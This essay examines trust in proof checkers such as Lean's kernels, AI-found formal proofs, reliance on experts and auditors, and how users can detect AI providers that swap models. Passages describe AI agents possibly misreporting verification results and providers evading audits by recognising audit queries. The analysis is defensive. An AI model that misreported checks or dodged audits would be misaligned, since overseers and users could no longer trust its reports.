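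Logicians know quite precisely what they have to assume to trust Lean's logic. It is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean's logic and this extended set theory also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts the extended theory can therefore accept what Lean's logic proves about numbers without any further logical assumption. Most mathematicians already rely on ZFC, so the existence of inaccessible cardinals is the only new assumption for them.

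Paulson, Isabelle's creator, thinks people make too much of Gödel's theorem here. He argues in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) that it limits proofs that a logic is consistent, but not proofs that a program follows that logic's rules. He leaves consistency to logicians and wants the builders of proof assistants to concentrate on whether their programs follow the rules. The Lean bugs of 2026 support this division of labour. In the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the rules were sound but the kernel failed to apply them, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent anyone from ruling out such mistakes.

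### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche soon had a prominent test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had used Claude to find. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a function closely related to the prime numbers equals zero. The Lean proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

Nobody could read that much in a day, and no readable version was ready. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing one with the help of AI. His draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). People who believed the result that week were relying almost entirely on programs.

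The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at first declined to check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a newer con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. Nanoda also accepted the proof, in about 28 minutes on 80 threads, as did lean4lean. Declining was the safe response to an unsupported definition. But a consistency proof covers only the version of the program it is about, so one for the con-leche that came with Lean would not cover the newer version that accepted the proof.

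The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. The checkers read this export, which contains no code to run, so a malicious program in the Lean files could not have interfered with them. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and experts had vetted that statement.

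According to the announcement, con-leche and con-ron have been proved, "relative to set theory", to be unable to accept a false proof. That guarantee also depends on the official kernel and the compilers, which this description omits. The omission matters little in this case, because the official kernel and several other checkers also accepted the Riemann proof, and an invalid proof would have had to get past all of them.

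### When AI writes the verifier

Claude took part in nearly every stage of this work. It helped find the proof, and it wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks. It may therefore look as though Claude was checking its own work.

The proofs themselves are not a problem because, as Adam Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now*, the contents of a proof hardly matter once its statement is correct. Even if Claude had written con-leche carelessly or dishonestly, a false consistency theorem would still have had to pass the official kernel, which Claude did not write. Anyone who doubts that kernel can check the same proof with nanoda. Programs by other authors check Claude's work, so the checking is not circular.

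The checking would become circular if Lean's developers retired every other kernel and kept only con-leche, because con-leche would then be the only program checking its own consistency proof. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019), also by Carneiro, points out that a fault in a proof assistant may let it "prove" that it has none. Lean4lean can already check its own source code, which is a useful test, but a flawed version might pass it, just as Thompson's compiler could compile itself without any sign of trouble.

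AI-written statements are a more immediate danger, because no kernel can check whether a statement means what people think it means. The company Succinct had Claude formalise about thirty pages of cryptography for VEIL, a tool that makes proof systems zero-knowledge. Rahul Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own and never seemed to cheat. The work also revealed that one protocol's privacy property was slightly weaker than stated in the original paper. But Claude's statements contained errors that were easy to miss.

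In some cases, Claude had swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which is like confusing "for every lock there is a key that opens it" with "there is a key that opens every lock". In others, it had defined attackers who lacked information that a real attacker would have by that point. A system can be provably safe from such an attacker and still be easy to break. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to AI.

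The definition of a model in Con-leche's consistency theorem needs the same care. If it were so loose that every collection of theorems had a model, the theorem would be trivial and would not rule out any bug. Breitner's supervision is therefore more important for the definition than for the proof. The Riemann release's main theorem uses Mathlib's statement, but Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release wrote its own three statements about Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. Readers had to examine those afresh, and Rubinstein published an explanation of why they are right.

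An AI agent that runs the checks could also misreport the results. Sutherland and Rubinstein published enough detail for others to repeat the checks, although con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory for this proof. Deliberate deception is so far a theoretical worry. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### A foundation, a circle or an endless chain

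Philosophers have long discussed the same regress in reasons for belief. If one belief needs support from another, and that one from a third, the chain of reasons must stop somewhere, return to its start or go on forever. Foundationalists think it can stop at beliefs that need no further support. Coherentists think beliefs can support one another, and infinitists accept an endless chain.

For proof checkers, a foundation would be something simple enough for people to examine directly. Carneiro's Metamath Zero project aims for this by reducing the trusted part of a verifier to its machine code and the statement that the verifier is correct. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) treats Lean's kernel as a kind of foundation. It argues that mathematicians used to depend on one person's judgement of another, and can now depend on "a small, public, repeatable procedure". Such a foundation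 does not have to be certain. ZFC has no proof of consistency that would satisfy a determined sceptic, but mathematicians have worked with it for about a century without finding a contradiction.

In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), the mathematician Thomas Hales expected proof assistants to verify one another until an error in one would mean that all the major ones had failed together. Such agreement is good evidence only if the programs could easily have disagreed, since five copies of one kernel would always agree, whether right or wrong.

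Nobody can run an endless chain of checks. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* suggests that each further check can raise the probability that a proof is correct, though never to 100%. Lean's users combine foundational assumptions, that set theory is consistent and that their computers work, with mutual support from several kernels that check the same proofs.

### What a further check costs

A defender of the replacement argument could say that the regress defeats it only if each step requires as much trust as the last. If every new checker is simpler and better tested than the one before, the remaining doubt eventually becomes small enough to ignore.

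Checking a checker with a second program can reduce the risk of error even if users have to trust the second program as much as they had to trust the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that con-leche has a flaw and, if it does, a 10% chance that the official kernel would still accept the proof that it has none. The chance that con-leche is flawed and has an accepted proof is then 1%, down from 10%. An equally fallible third program that checked the same proof and erred independently would reduce it to 0.1%.

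The risk falls by less or not at all if the programs share faults, as some of Lean's checkers did, even when each program is simple and well tested. The programs' independence can therefore matter more than how much work each step takes.

A fault in the official kernel does not create a fault in con-leche. Each further check is another chance to catch an error, as the second compiler is in Wheeler's method, and does harm only if it makes people careless. The objection is persuasive because it instead treats the checks as links in a chain, where one weak link breaks the whole.

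Some errors get past every check. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that con-leche has a flaw that its consistency theorem fails to rule out because of a badly chosen definition. Adding more kernels cannot reduce the risk below 0.5%, because they would all be checking the wrong theorem. After two or three independent checks, rereading the definitions would help more than adding another kernel.

The regress alone therefore does not refute premise 4, which rules out only new trust. A mathematician who accepted the Riemann proof was already relying on ZFC and a working computer. The definitions and kernels are new, but a mathematician who can read them and compile them independently needs very little additional trust in other people. Someone who cannot, such as the researcher with the medical questions, still depends on people who have done so.

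## Relying on experts and auditors

Like most people who would use a verifier, the researcher with the medical questions cannot judge its source code. Premise 4 of the replacement argument allows such users to have someone else do the check, provided that this adds no new trust. But when an expert reports that a verifier is sound, they cannot assess the evidence for that conclusion.

### Believing something because others have the evidence

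People rely on others for most of what they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists beliefs for which he has no evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that this kind of reliance, which he calls epistemic dependence, can still be rational. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to believe that A has such reasons, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B doesn't understand A's reasons and lacks the talent to ever understand them.

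Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. They and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, then examined some 2.5 million pictures to find the 47 events they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows results like this one.

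A layperson who asks a second expert about the first still depends on experts, because they are relying on the second expert's opinion of the first. Hardwig thinks it is usually rational for laypeople to defer, because those who insist on judging for themselves will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that people who rely on an expert depend on the expert's character as well as ability. Suppose an auditor reports that FlashProve's verifier is sound. The user needs the auditor to be competent, to have read all the code, to report honestly, and to recognise which parts were too hard to judge. The user has seen none of this work. Hardwig calls such trust "at least partially blind".

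Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that this view is too pessimistic, because laypeople can learn about an expert's reliability without sharing the expert's knowledge. For example, someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a stranger describe the passing traffic, then opens their eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded. The listener now has a good reason to doubt the descriptions, without having checked any of them against the traffic.

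Goldman is right that dependence need not be blind. Kappel, in *Believing on trust*, goes further and proposes a way that trust itself can give someone knowledge in cases like Hardwig's. But neither reply saves the second half of premise 4, because a user with excellent reasons to trust an auditor is still trusting the auditor.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

A hospital manager may have to decide whether to rely on a verifier that one cryptographer calls sound and another calls flawed. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between two such experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and their track records.

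The manager cannot follow most of the cryptographers' arguments, but can notice if one of them answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as weak evidence of expertise, since a practised debater can give the same impression. However, a critic can show that a proof assistant is flawed by making it accept that 0 = 1, which any layperson can see is false. A defender has no demonstration this simple, so laypeople can learn that a verifier is broken much more easily than they can learn that it is sound.

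The agreement of other experts helps only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Goldman shows this with conditional probabilities. Suppose auditors X and Y both approve a verifier. The strength of this evidence is a ratio, which is the product of two others:

P(both approve | sound) / P(both approve | flawed) = [P(X approves | sound) / P(X approves | flawed)] × [P(Y approves | X approves, sound) / P(Y approves | X approves, flawed)]

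Suppose reviewer X approves 90% of sound verifiers and 30% of flawed ones, and is therefore three times as likely to approve a sound one. If a manager initially thinks a verifier is equally likely to be sound or flawed, X's approval raises the probability that it is sound to 75%. If a second reviewer, Y, is just as reliable and works independently, Y's approval raises the probability to 90%. If Y always endorses X's conclusion, the probability stays at 75%. Y might instead read X's report and do some checking, approving 96% of the sound verifiers that X approved and 80% of the flawed ones that X approved. Y is then only 1.2 times as likely to approve a sound verifier as a flawed one, and Y's approval raises the probability to only about 78%.

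Credentials and ratings are experts' appraisals of other experts. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because examiners award qualifications to people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Credentials and ratings show the manager that a cryptographer is competent in general, but not how closely the cryptographer read this code. They are also little help in revealing an error that the whole field has missed. In 2019 the company behind Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides its users' payments with zero-knowledge proofs, disclosed a flaw that could have let someone create counterfeit coins without detection. The flaw came from a published construction that expert cryptographers had studied for years. One of the company's cryptographers found it in 2018, and the company saw no sign that anyone had exploited it.

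A layperson can often find out about experts' interests more easily than about their abilities. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The hospital manager should therefore ask who pays each cryptographer. If the verifier is FlashProve's, approval from an Anthropic employee counts for less than approval from a competitor's employee. People who earn money or reputation by breaking verifiers have the opposite interest. If they really try to break one and fail, that is better evidence than its author's assurance.

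Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Many correct predictions would show a layperson that astronomers know something. Auditors of verifiers don't make predictions the public can check this way, because no single event shows that a verifier has no flaws. The manager could count how many systems each auditor approved that later turned out to be broken, but a clean record could mean either that the auditor is good or that nobody else has looked for flaws.

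Goldman does not claim that laypeople can always reach a justified choice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends no longer trying to solve the problem he posed. The hospital manager's evidence seems good enough to rule out some verifiers, such as one with a published exploit or one that only its seller has examined. It is much less useful for choosing between two that have passed a few audits.

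### Where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* explains why some fields are harder for outsiders to judge than others. People without training can tell whether a mechanic has fixed a car, but they can't tell a good proof in number theory from what Nguyen calls "mechanically generated garbage". He calls fields like number theory subtle.

Outsiders can still assess a subtle field if another field with visible results relies on it. Most people cannot judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. A subtle field with no such connection is a cognitive island, where a person has to be an expert to identify the experts. Nguyen suggests morality and art criticism as likely examples.

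It is hard to tell whether a verifier is sound, because a broken one accepts honest proofs just as a working one does. Some blockchains use SNARKs to protect their customers' money, and if someone could forge those proofs, customers might notice money missing. Years without a theft are therefore some evidence that those systems work, and a layperson can understand it. But this is weak evidence about a new verifier for language models, which uses different equations. Forged proofs about chatbot replies would also be harder to notice, because no money would go missing.

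Nguyen also describes a trap for people on or near an island, the runaway echo chamber. They choose advisers using their own mistaken ideas, and the advisers then reinforce the mistakes, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. For example, a manager who thinks that security depends on the number of theorems proved will prefer a consultant who advertises thousands of them. The consultant's advice will then make the manager even less likely to ask what was proved.

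### The dispute over computer proofs

Mathematicians faced a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, the first famous theorem proved with a computer's help. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The computer examined well over a thousand cases, more than anyone could check by hand.

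The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could read a proof through and see that each step followed. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius named Simon that they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, and is more reasonable only because people have evidence that computers are reliable. This evidence comes from experience, as it does in physics.

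Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He had already defended the principle, quoted by Goldman, that people may accept what they understand and others present as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". They do not need evidence that speakers are usually right. Burge extended this principle to computers that give mathematical results. A person has to read such a result from a screen, but a mathematician also uses sight to read a proof on paper and memory to recall its earlier steps. Burge thinks that in both cases these faculties give people access to the reasons without being among the reasons. On this view, a person could learn a theorem from a computer and still know it a priori, meaning by reason rather than observation.

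Burge's view explains how a child can learn arithmetic from a teacher without first studying the teacher's reliability. It helps less when there are grounds for doubt. After July 2026, a careful person had to ask which version of Lean had checked a proof and whether that version contained a known bug, and only observation could answer those questions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, his wider theory of knowledge also requires reliability, so beliefs formed in an unreliable way cannot count as knowledge.

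In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) accepts that people have to take some computer proofs partly on faith, but denies that this makes mathematics an experimental science. Extensive calculations have long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody accepts them as a proof.

Tymoczko and Burge agree that people who accept a long computer proof rely on a source whose work they have not followed. Whether the knowledge they gain is a priori therefore matters little to the argument that verifiable computation can replace trust.

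### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a different criticism in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, arguing that no proof, by hand or machine, is convincing by itself. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have heard the proof, restated it in their own terms, used it in other work and connected it to other fields. This process can take years to catch an error. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, two teams of topologists announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs and could not find a mistake in either. Opinion shifted towards one result only after a third team's proof supported it.

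De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs of program correctness cannot go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read, so people can only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". The three predicted that program verification was bound to fail.

Computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who answered them in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that the article made some excellent observations but unfairly framed the debate as one between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts, with no one in between. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proof is social but see no conflict with formal verification, which they think should help people work together.

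Later events favour these critics. When Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, the social process failed. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and then, as Science reported, told the editor that they were only "99 percent" certain. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was readable but wrong. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's later proof in full, but the theorem has since passed a far stricter check, a formal proof that Georges Gonthier describes in *Formal Proof*.

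De Millo and colleagues were still right that belief in a proof depends on what a community does, but the community now examines different things. Nobody read the Riemann proof in full, but people compiled it, vetted its statement and tried to break the kernels that checked it. An outsider who knows about this work has good reasons to believe the result, while one who knows only that "Lean accepted it" is in not much better a position than the reader De Millo and colleagues had in mind.

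### Whether a checker is an authority

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers that October. Friedman uses the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a deductive argument is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. Lean automates the sceptic's role, which Friedman considers a poor substitute for human doubt because mathematicians who question a claim also correct and sharpen their own mental picture of it. By his standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

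Part of this complaint concerns understanding, which was never part of the replacement argument. The rest concerns whether relying on a checker differs in kind from relying on a person, and in some respects it does. A kernel has no career interest in the result, applies the same rules whoever submits the proof, and does not get tired during a long one. Of the qualities that Hardwig requires of an expert, only competence has a counterpart in a program, since a program cannot be dishonest. Someone who suspects that a particular run went wrong can also repeat it exactly, which nobody can do with a referee's judgement.

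These differences benefit people who run the checker. Friedman could run Lean on OpenAI's files, and would then depend on the people who wrote and tested Lean but not on OpenAI's report of Lean's output. A hospital manager who reads in a newsletter that a verifier accepted a proof depends on the newsletter's writer, whoever ran the verifier, and the specialists who judged it sound, any of whom can be careless or dishonest. "Appeal to authority" therefore describes the manager's position better than Friedman's.

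### When regulators assess the people

Governments have long had to approve machines that their own staff could not fully assess. Nguyen says he trusts aeronautical engineers as a profession because planes rarely crash, but a regulator has to decide whether a new design is safe before it carries any passengers.

In *Trust and Technology* (2010), the sociologist John Downer studied how the US Federal Aviation Administration relies on experts. The people who best understand a new aircraft system usually work for its manufacturer, so the agency appoints some of the manufacturer's engineers to inspect and approve work on its behalf. It judges those engineers by their experience, their reputation and how they behave in meetings. Downer concludes that when regulators cannot assess a machine, they judge the people who built it instead, although the official tests and standards make the process look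 like a judgement about the machine alone.

This arrangement has a very good safety record overall, which suggests that judging people can work. But after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators for a US House committee found that some of the appointed engineers had known of problems without telling the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the appointed engineers who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

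A regulator that accepted proofs from AI companies could end up in the same position. Unless it employed cryptographers, its confidence in the proofs would depend on its opinion of the people who wrote and audited the verifier, even though the proofs would look like direct evidence about the machine. The regulator would have one advantage over the aviation agency, because an AI company can publish its verifier without revealing its model, as Anthropic did. The regulator can then ask engineers who have never worked for the company to examine the verifier.

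### Whether audits displace trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the value of more auditing in *A Question of Trust*, a series of BBC lectures in 2002. Governments had responded to a supposed crisis of trust by making schools, hospitals and universities report on more and more targets. O'Neill argued that this often made things worse, because professionals began to focus on what the auditors measured instead of on their patients or pupils, and the constant checking conveyed suspicion. She also argued that audits didn't remove the need for trust, since the public then had to trust the auditors, and even a long chain of guarantees is useless unless it ends with someone trustworthy.

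But unaudited professionals have sometimes deserved much less trust than they received. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, a public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have at a typical hospital. An anaesthetist there had collected figures on the deaths, but the hospital was slow to act. Better auditing could have saved lives. O'Neill wanted checking to take the form of "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain their work to independent people with enough time and expertise to judge it.

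Proofs avoid one of the faults that O'Neill found in audits, which is that an institution can meet a target without providing the good service it stands for. A hospital can meet a target for waiting times by keeping patients in ambulances outside. A provider cannot convince a sound verifier that particular weights produced a reply unless they did. Her objection still applies to the choice of what to prove. If regulators reward companies for the number of claims they prove, companies will prove whatever is easiest, and may give less attention to dangers that nobody can formalise.

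### Who audits AI companies

In early 2026, audits of leading AI models were still largely voluntary. Outside evaluators tested some models before release, but developers usually decided who tested them and when. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, and several evaluators of AI models also work under contract to developers. Others try to avoid this conflict of interest. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. Both organizations still depend on developers' cooperation, so an evaluator that causes too much trouble may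 lose access to the next model.

Auditors' access to AI systems varies widely. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds. With black-box access, auditors can only send prompts and read replies. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers things like training data, documents and staff. Casper and colleagues argue that audits need more than black-box access, which was the most common kind. Even an auditor with better access may have to take a company's word. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model's training, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication.

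In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 covers audits of particular systems over a limited time, in which auditors must rely on much of what the company tells them. Level 4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. They recommended Level 1 as a starting point for all developers of leading models, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

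Proofs would add least at level 1, where the auditor already accepts much of the company's account, and most at levels 3 and 4, which require evidence that a dishonest company could not fake. At those levels, a proof of inference could replace an auditor's word that the public is using the model that passed the tests. A proof could also show that secret weights reached a certain score on the auditor's questions, so nobody would have to trust the auditor to report the score correctly. But no proof could replace the auditor's opinion that those were the right questions, or that the company's staff would have reported a problem if they had found one.

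## What individuals can check, and what many checkers achieve together

The first half of premise 4 is that people who rely on a claim can check it themselves, without depending on experts or auditors. FlashProve's users have the right to check, because Anthropic published the verifier, and one proof takes only about 17 seconds. But some people with the right to check lack the skill or the equipment, and many who have both never check. Researchers have studied elections and messaging apps to measure how often people check.

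### Voters who could have noticed

In parts of the United States, voters choose candidates on a touch screen, and a ballot-marking device prints a paper ballot for them to review and scan. If malicious software alters the printout, a recount of the paper ballots will not reveal the change, because only the voter knows which candidates they chose.

Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters would notice a voting machine misprinting their choices in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020). They recruited 241 people at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told them the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. The researchers modified real voting machines so that every printout had an error in one of its 13 races. Of the 91 participants who received no prompting, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and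 only 6.6% told a poll worker about the error.

A sign asking voters to check made no measurable difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group did not notice it. Spoken reminders after printing raised the reporting rate to 14%. The most effective method was to give people a list of candidates to vote for and then ask whether they had carefully reviewed each selection. In that group, 18 of 21 people reported the error.

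Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured separately whether people examined their printed ballots and whether those who did could find an error. Only 25 of the 108 people in their mock election examined the altered printout, but 19 of those 25 spotted a change. Of the people reminded repeatedly, 44% looked, compared with 2% of the others.

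The 25 who looked may have been unusually careful, so their success does not show that most voters could do as well. But a later experiment, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum and colleagues, 2022), required everyone to check, and participants made only four errors in 1,440 contests. Most voters seem able to check their ballots but don't do it.

### Friends who had to compare keys

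Messaging apps such as WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The company's server sends each phone the other's encryption key. A dishonest server could substitute its own key and read the messages. Two users can rule this out by comparing a long number shown on their phones or by scanning a code.

In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked 36 pairs of people who knew each other to send a credit card number through WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. The team told the first 12 pairs to make sure they were really talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages. These pairs completed the comparison of encryption keys in only 14% of attempts. Most relied on recognising a voice or face, or asked questions that only their friend could answer. None of these methods reveals an eavesdropper who passes everything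 on unchanged.

The other 24 pairs first read slides explaining that they needed to compare keys, and they succeeded 79% of the time. Finding and completing the comparison took about 11 minutes on average. Some pairs still compared the keys insecurely. On Facebook Messenger, ten pairs sent the key as text in the chat they were trying to check, where an eavesdropper could have replaced it.

Checking a proof about an AI model requires less of the user, because a program can do it in the background. The rates in these experiments are probably too pessimistic for a verifier that runs by default, but they are a fair warning about one that users must find, install and start. Even with an automatic verifier, someone must check that the commitment is to the right model, much as the friends had to check that they had the right keys.

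### A proof too large for one mathematician's computer

Kevin Buzzard had the skill and motivation to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not the equipment. He writes on Xena that Anthropic asked him to look at the code and that his computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled.

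Buzzard also looked for cheating by having an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He then inspected the roughly 100 lines it found.

The company whose claim Buzzard was checking had provided the machine, and whoever controls a machine can in principle make it display a false result. This is a minor worry here, because the code is public and anyone can compile it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's figure of 5 hours and 52 minutes for a full build on a machine about the size of Buzzard's. If such a machine rents for $10 an hour, repeating the check costs about $60, which most mathematicians could afford.

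As proofs grow, fewer people may be able to check them. In October 2026, de Moura pointed to a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and to proposals for libraries of over a billion. He wrote that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size. But checkers are improving, and a month later con-leche checked the 17-million-line Riemann proof in a few minutes.

### A right to check without expert knowledge

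In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on machines that stored their votes only electronically. After two people filed complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* declared the use of these machines unconstitutional. It required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

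The court's main concern was that one mistake or manipulation in a program can affect many votes and is hard to see from outside. A federal institute had tested the machines, and a ministry had approved them. The court held that official tests, security measures and even published source code could not make up for citizens' inability to check for themselves, partly because only specialists can evaluate such evidence. It did not ban voting computers altogether, since a machine that also prints a paper record for the voter to check could meet the standard.

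The court derived this standard from the role of elections in a democracy, so it does not apply to a company selling access to a chatbot. But suppose a government used an AI model to decide who receives housing benefit and wanted to meet the same standard. Proving that an approved model made each decision would not be enough, because applicants could not judge the verifier without expert knowledge. If the benefit had a clear formula, the government could instead send each applicant the facts and the rule behind the decision, so that the applicant could redo the calculation by hand. Nobody could redo a neural network's calculation by hand, so the standard would probably rule out leaving a model to judge how likely an applicant was to commit fraud.

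The American experiments suggest that many voters would never look at the paper record the court had in mind. But the court required only that people be able to check, and elections have never relied on every voter checking everything. A citizen can watch the count at one polling station but has to rely on others to watch the rest.

### How a few checks can protect many people

A defender of the replacement argument can likewise say that not every AI user has to check. Suppose a provider sends one reply to each of 1,000 users, and each user independently has a 0.5% chance of checking the proof. On average, five will check. The chance that nobody checks is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so if the provider swaps the model for all 1,000 users, the chance that at least one catches it is about 99.3%.

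The same users provide much less protection against targeted cheating. The chance that someone catches the provider is about 22% if it gives 50 of them a substitute model, and 0.5% if it cheats only one.

Repeated cheating is riskier for the provider. If it cheats the same user once a day for a year, that user has about an 84% chance of catching it at least once. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to AI fine-tuning and inference, and also concludes that the odds for a single round understate how well spot checks deter cheating.

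A single auditor can do the work of many individual checkers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor send requests that look like any other user's and demand proofs after the replies arrive. The number of audits needed depends on the share of bad replies rather than on the size of the service. In the paper's example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit of a bad reply exposes it only 1% of the time. About 3,000 audits still give a 95% chance of catching the provider, which is very few for a service that handles billions of requests.

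A cautious provider would cheat on fewer replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes this as the hard case to detect and says it still saves the provider money. Proofs handle this case better than audits that infer the model from its answers. Zhang and colleagues' audit compares the random numbers that models produce. By their analysis, if the provider swaps in a similar model a tenth as often, the audit needs about 100 times as many queries to detect it. With sound proofs, the user needs only about ten times as many checks, because each check of a swapped reply is conclusive.

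### Keeping everyone on the same commitment

The 99.3% figure assumes that all 1,000 users check their proofs against the same commitment. A provider could publish a commitment to the advertised model but secretly give one user a commitment to a cheaper model. That user's proofs would all pass, even if the user checked every reply, and the other 999 users would see nothing wrong.

A public append-only log makes this harder. It is a list that anyone can read and add to, but that nobody can change without leaving evidence. It could work as follows:

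1. Providers add their commitments to the log.
2. The log's operator combines all the entries into one hash, in the same way that a provider can commit to a model's weights. The operator signs and publishes this hash, and repeats the process whenever the log grows.
3. The user's verifier accepts a commitment only if it comes with a short chain of hashes showing that it is in the log.
4. Another short chain shows that each new version of the log contains all the old entries, unchanged.

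A special commitment for one user would then be publicly visible, next to the one everyone else uses. The operator could still help the provider by showing that user a separate version of the log. To prevent this, users' programs have to compare the signed hashes they receive. If no chain connects two of them, the operator has kept two versions, and its signatures on both hashes prove it.

Websites prove their identity with certificates, and web browsers already use logs like this to detect false ones. But a log cannot show that a commitment is to the model the provider names, and it deters cheating only if someone reads it.

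### Checks that a provider cannot predict

Suppose five of the 1,000 users check every reply and the other 995 never check. On average, users still check 0.5% of replies, and they are certain to catch a provider that cheats everyone. But a provider that knows who the five are can cheat the other 995 without risk.

Providers may be able to guess which requests will be checked. Bernhard and colleagues found signs that voters who left some races blank were less likely to notice an error, although the difference was not statistically significant. They warn that malicious software could use such clues to choose which voters to target. According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), providers can recognise the special questions that some audits use to identify a model, so a provider could use the advertised model only for those questions. Guo and colleagues have to assume that the provider cannot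 tell the auditor's requests from other people's.

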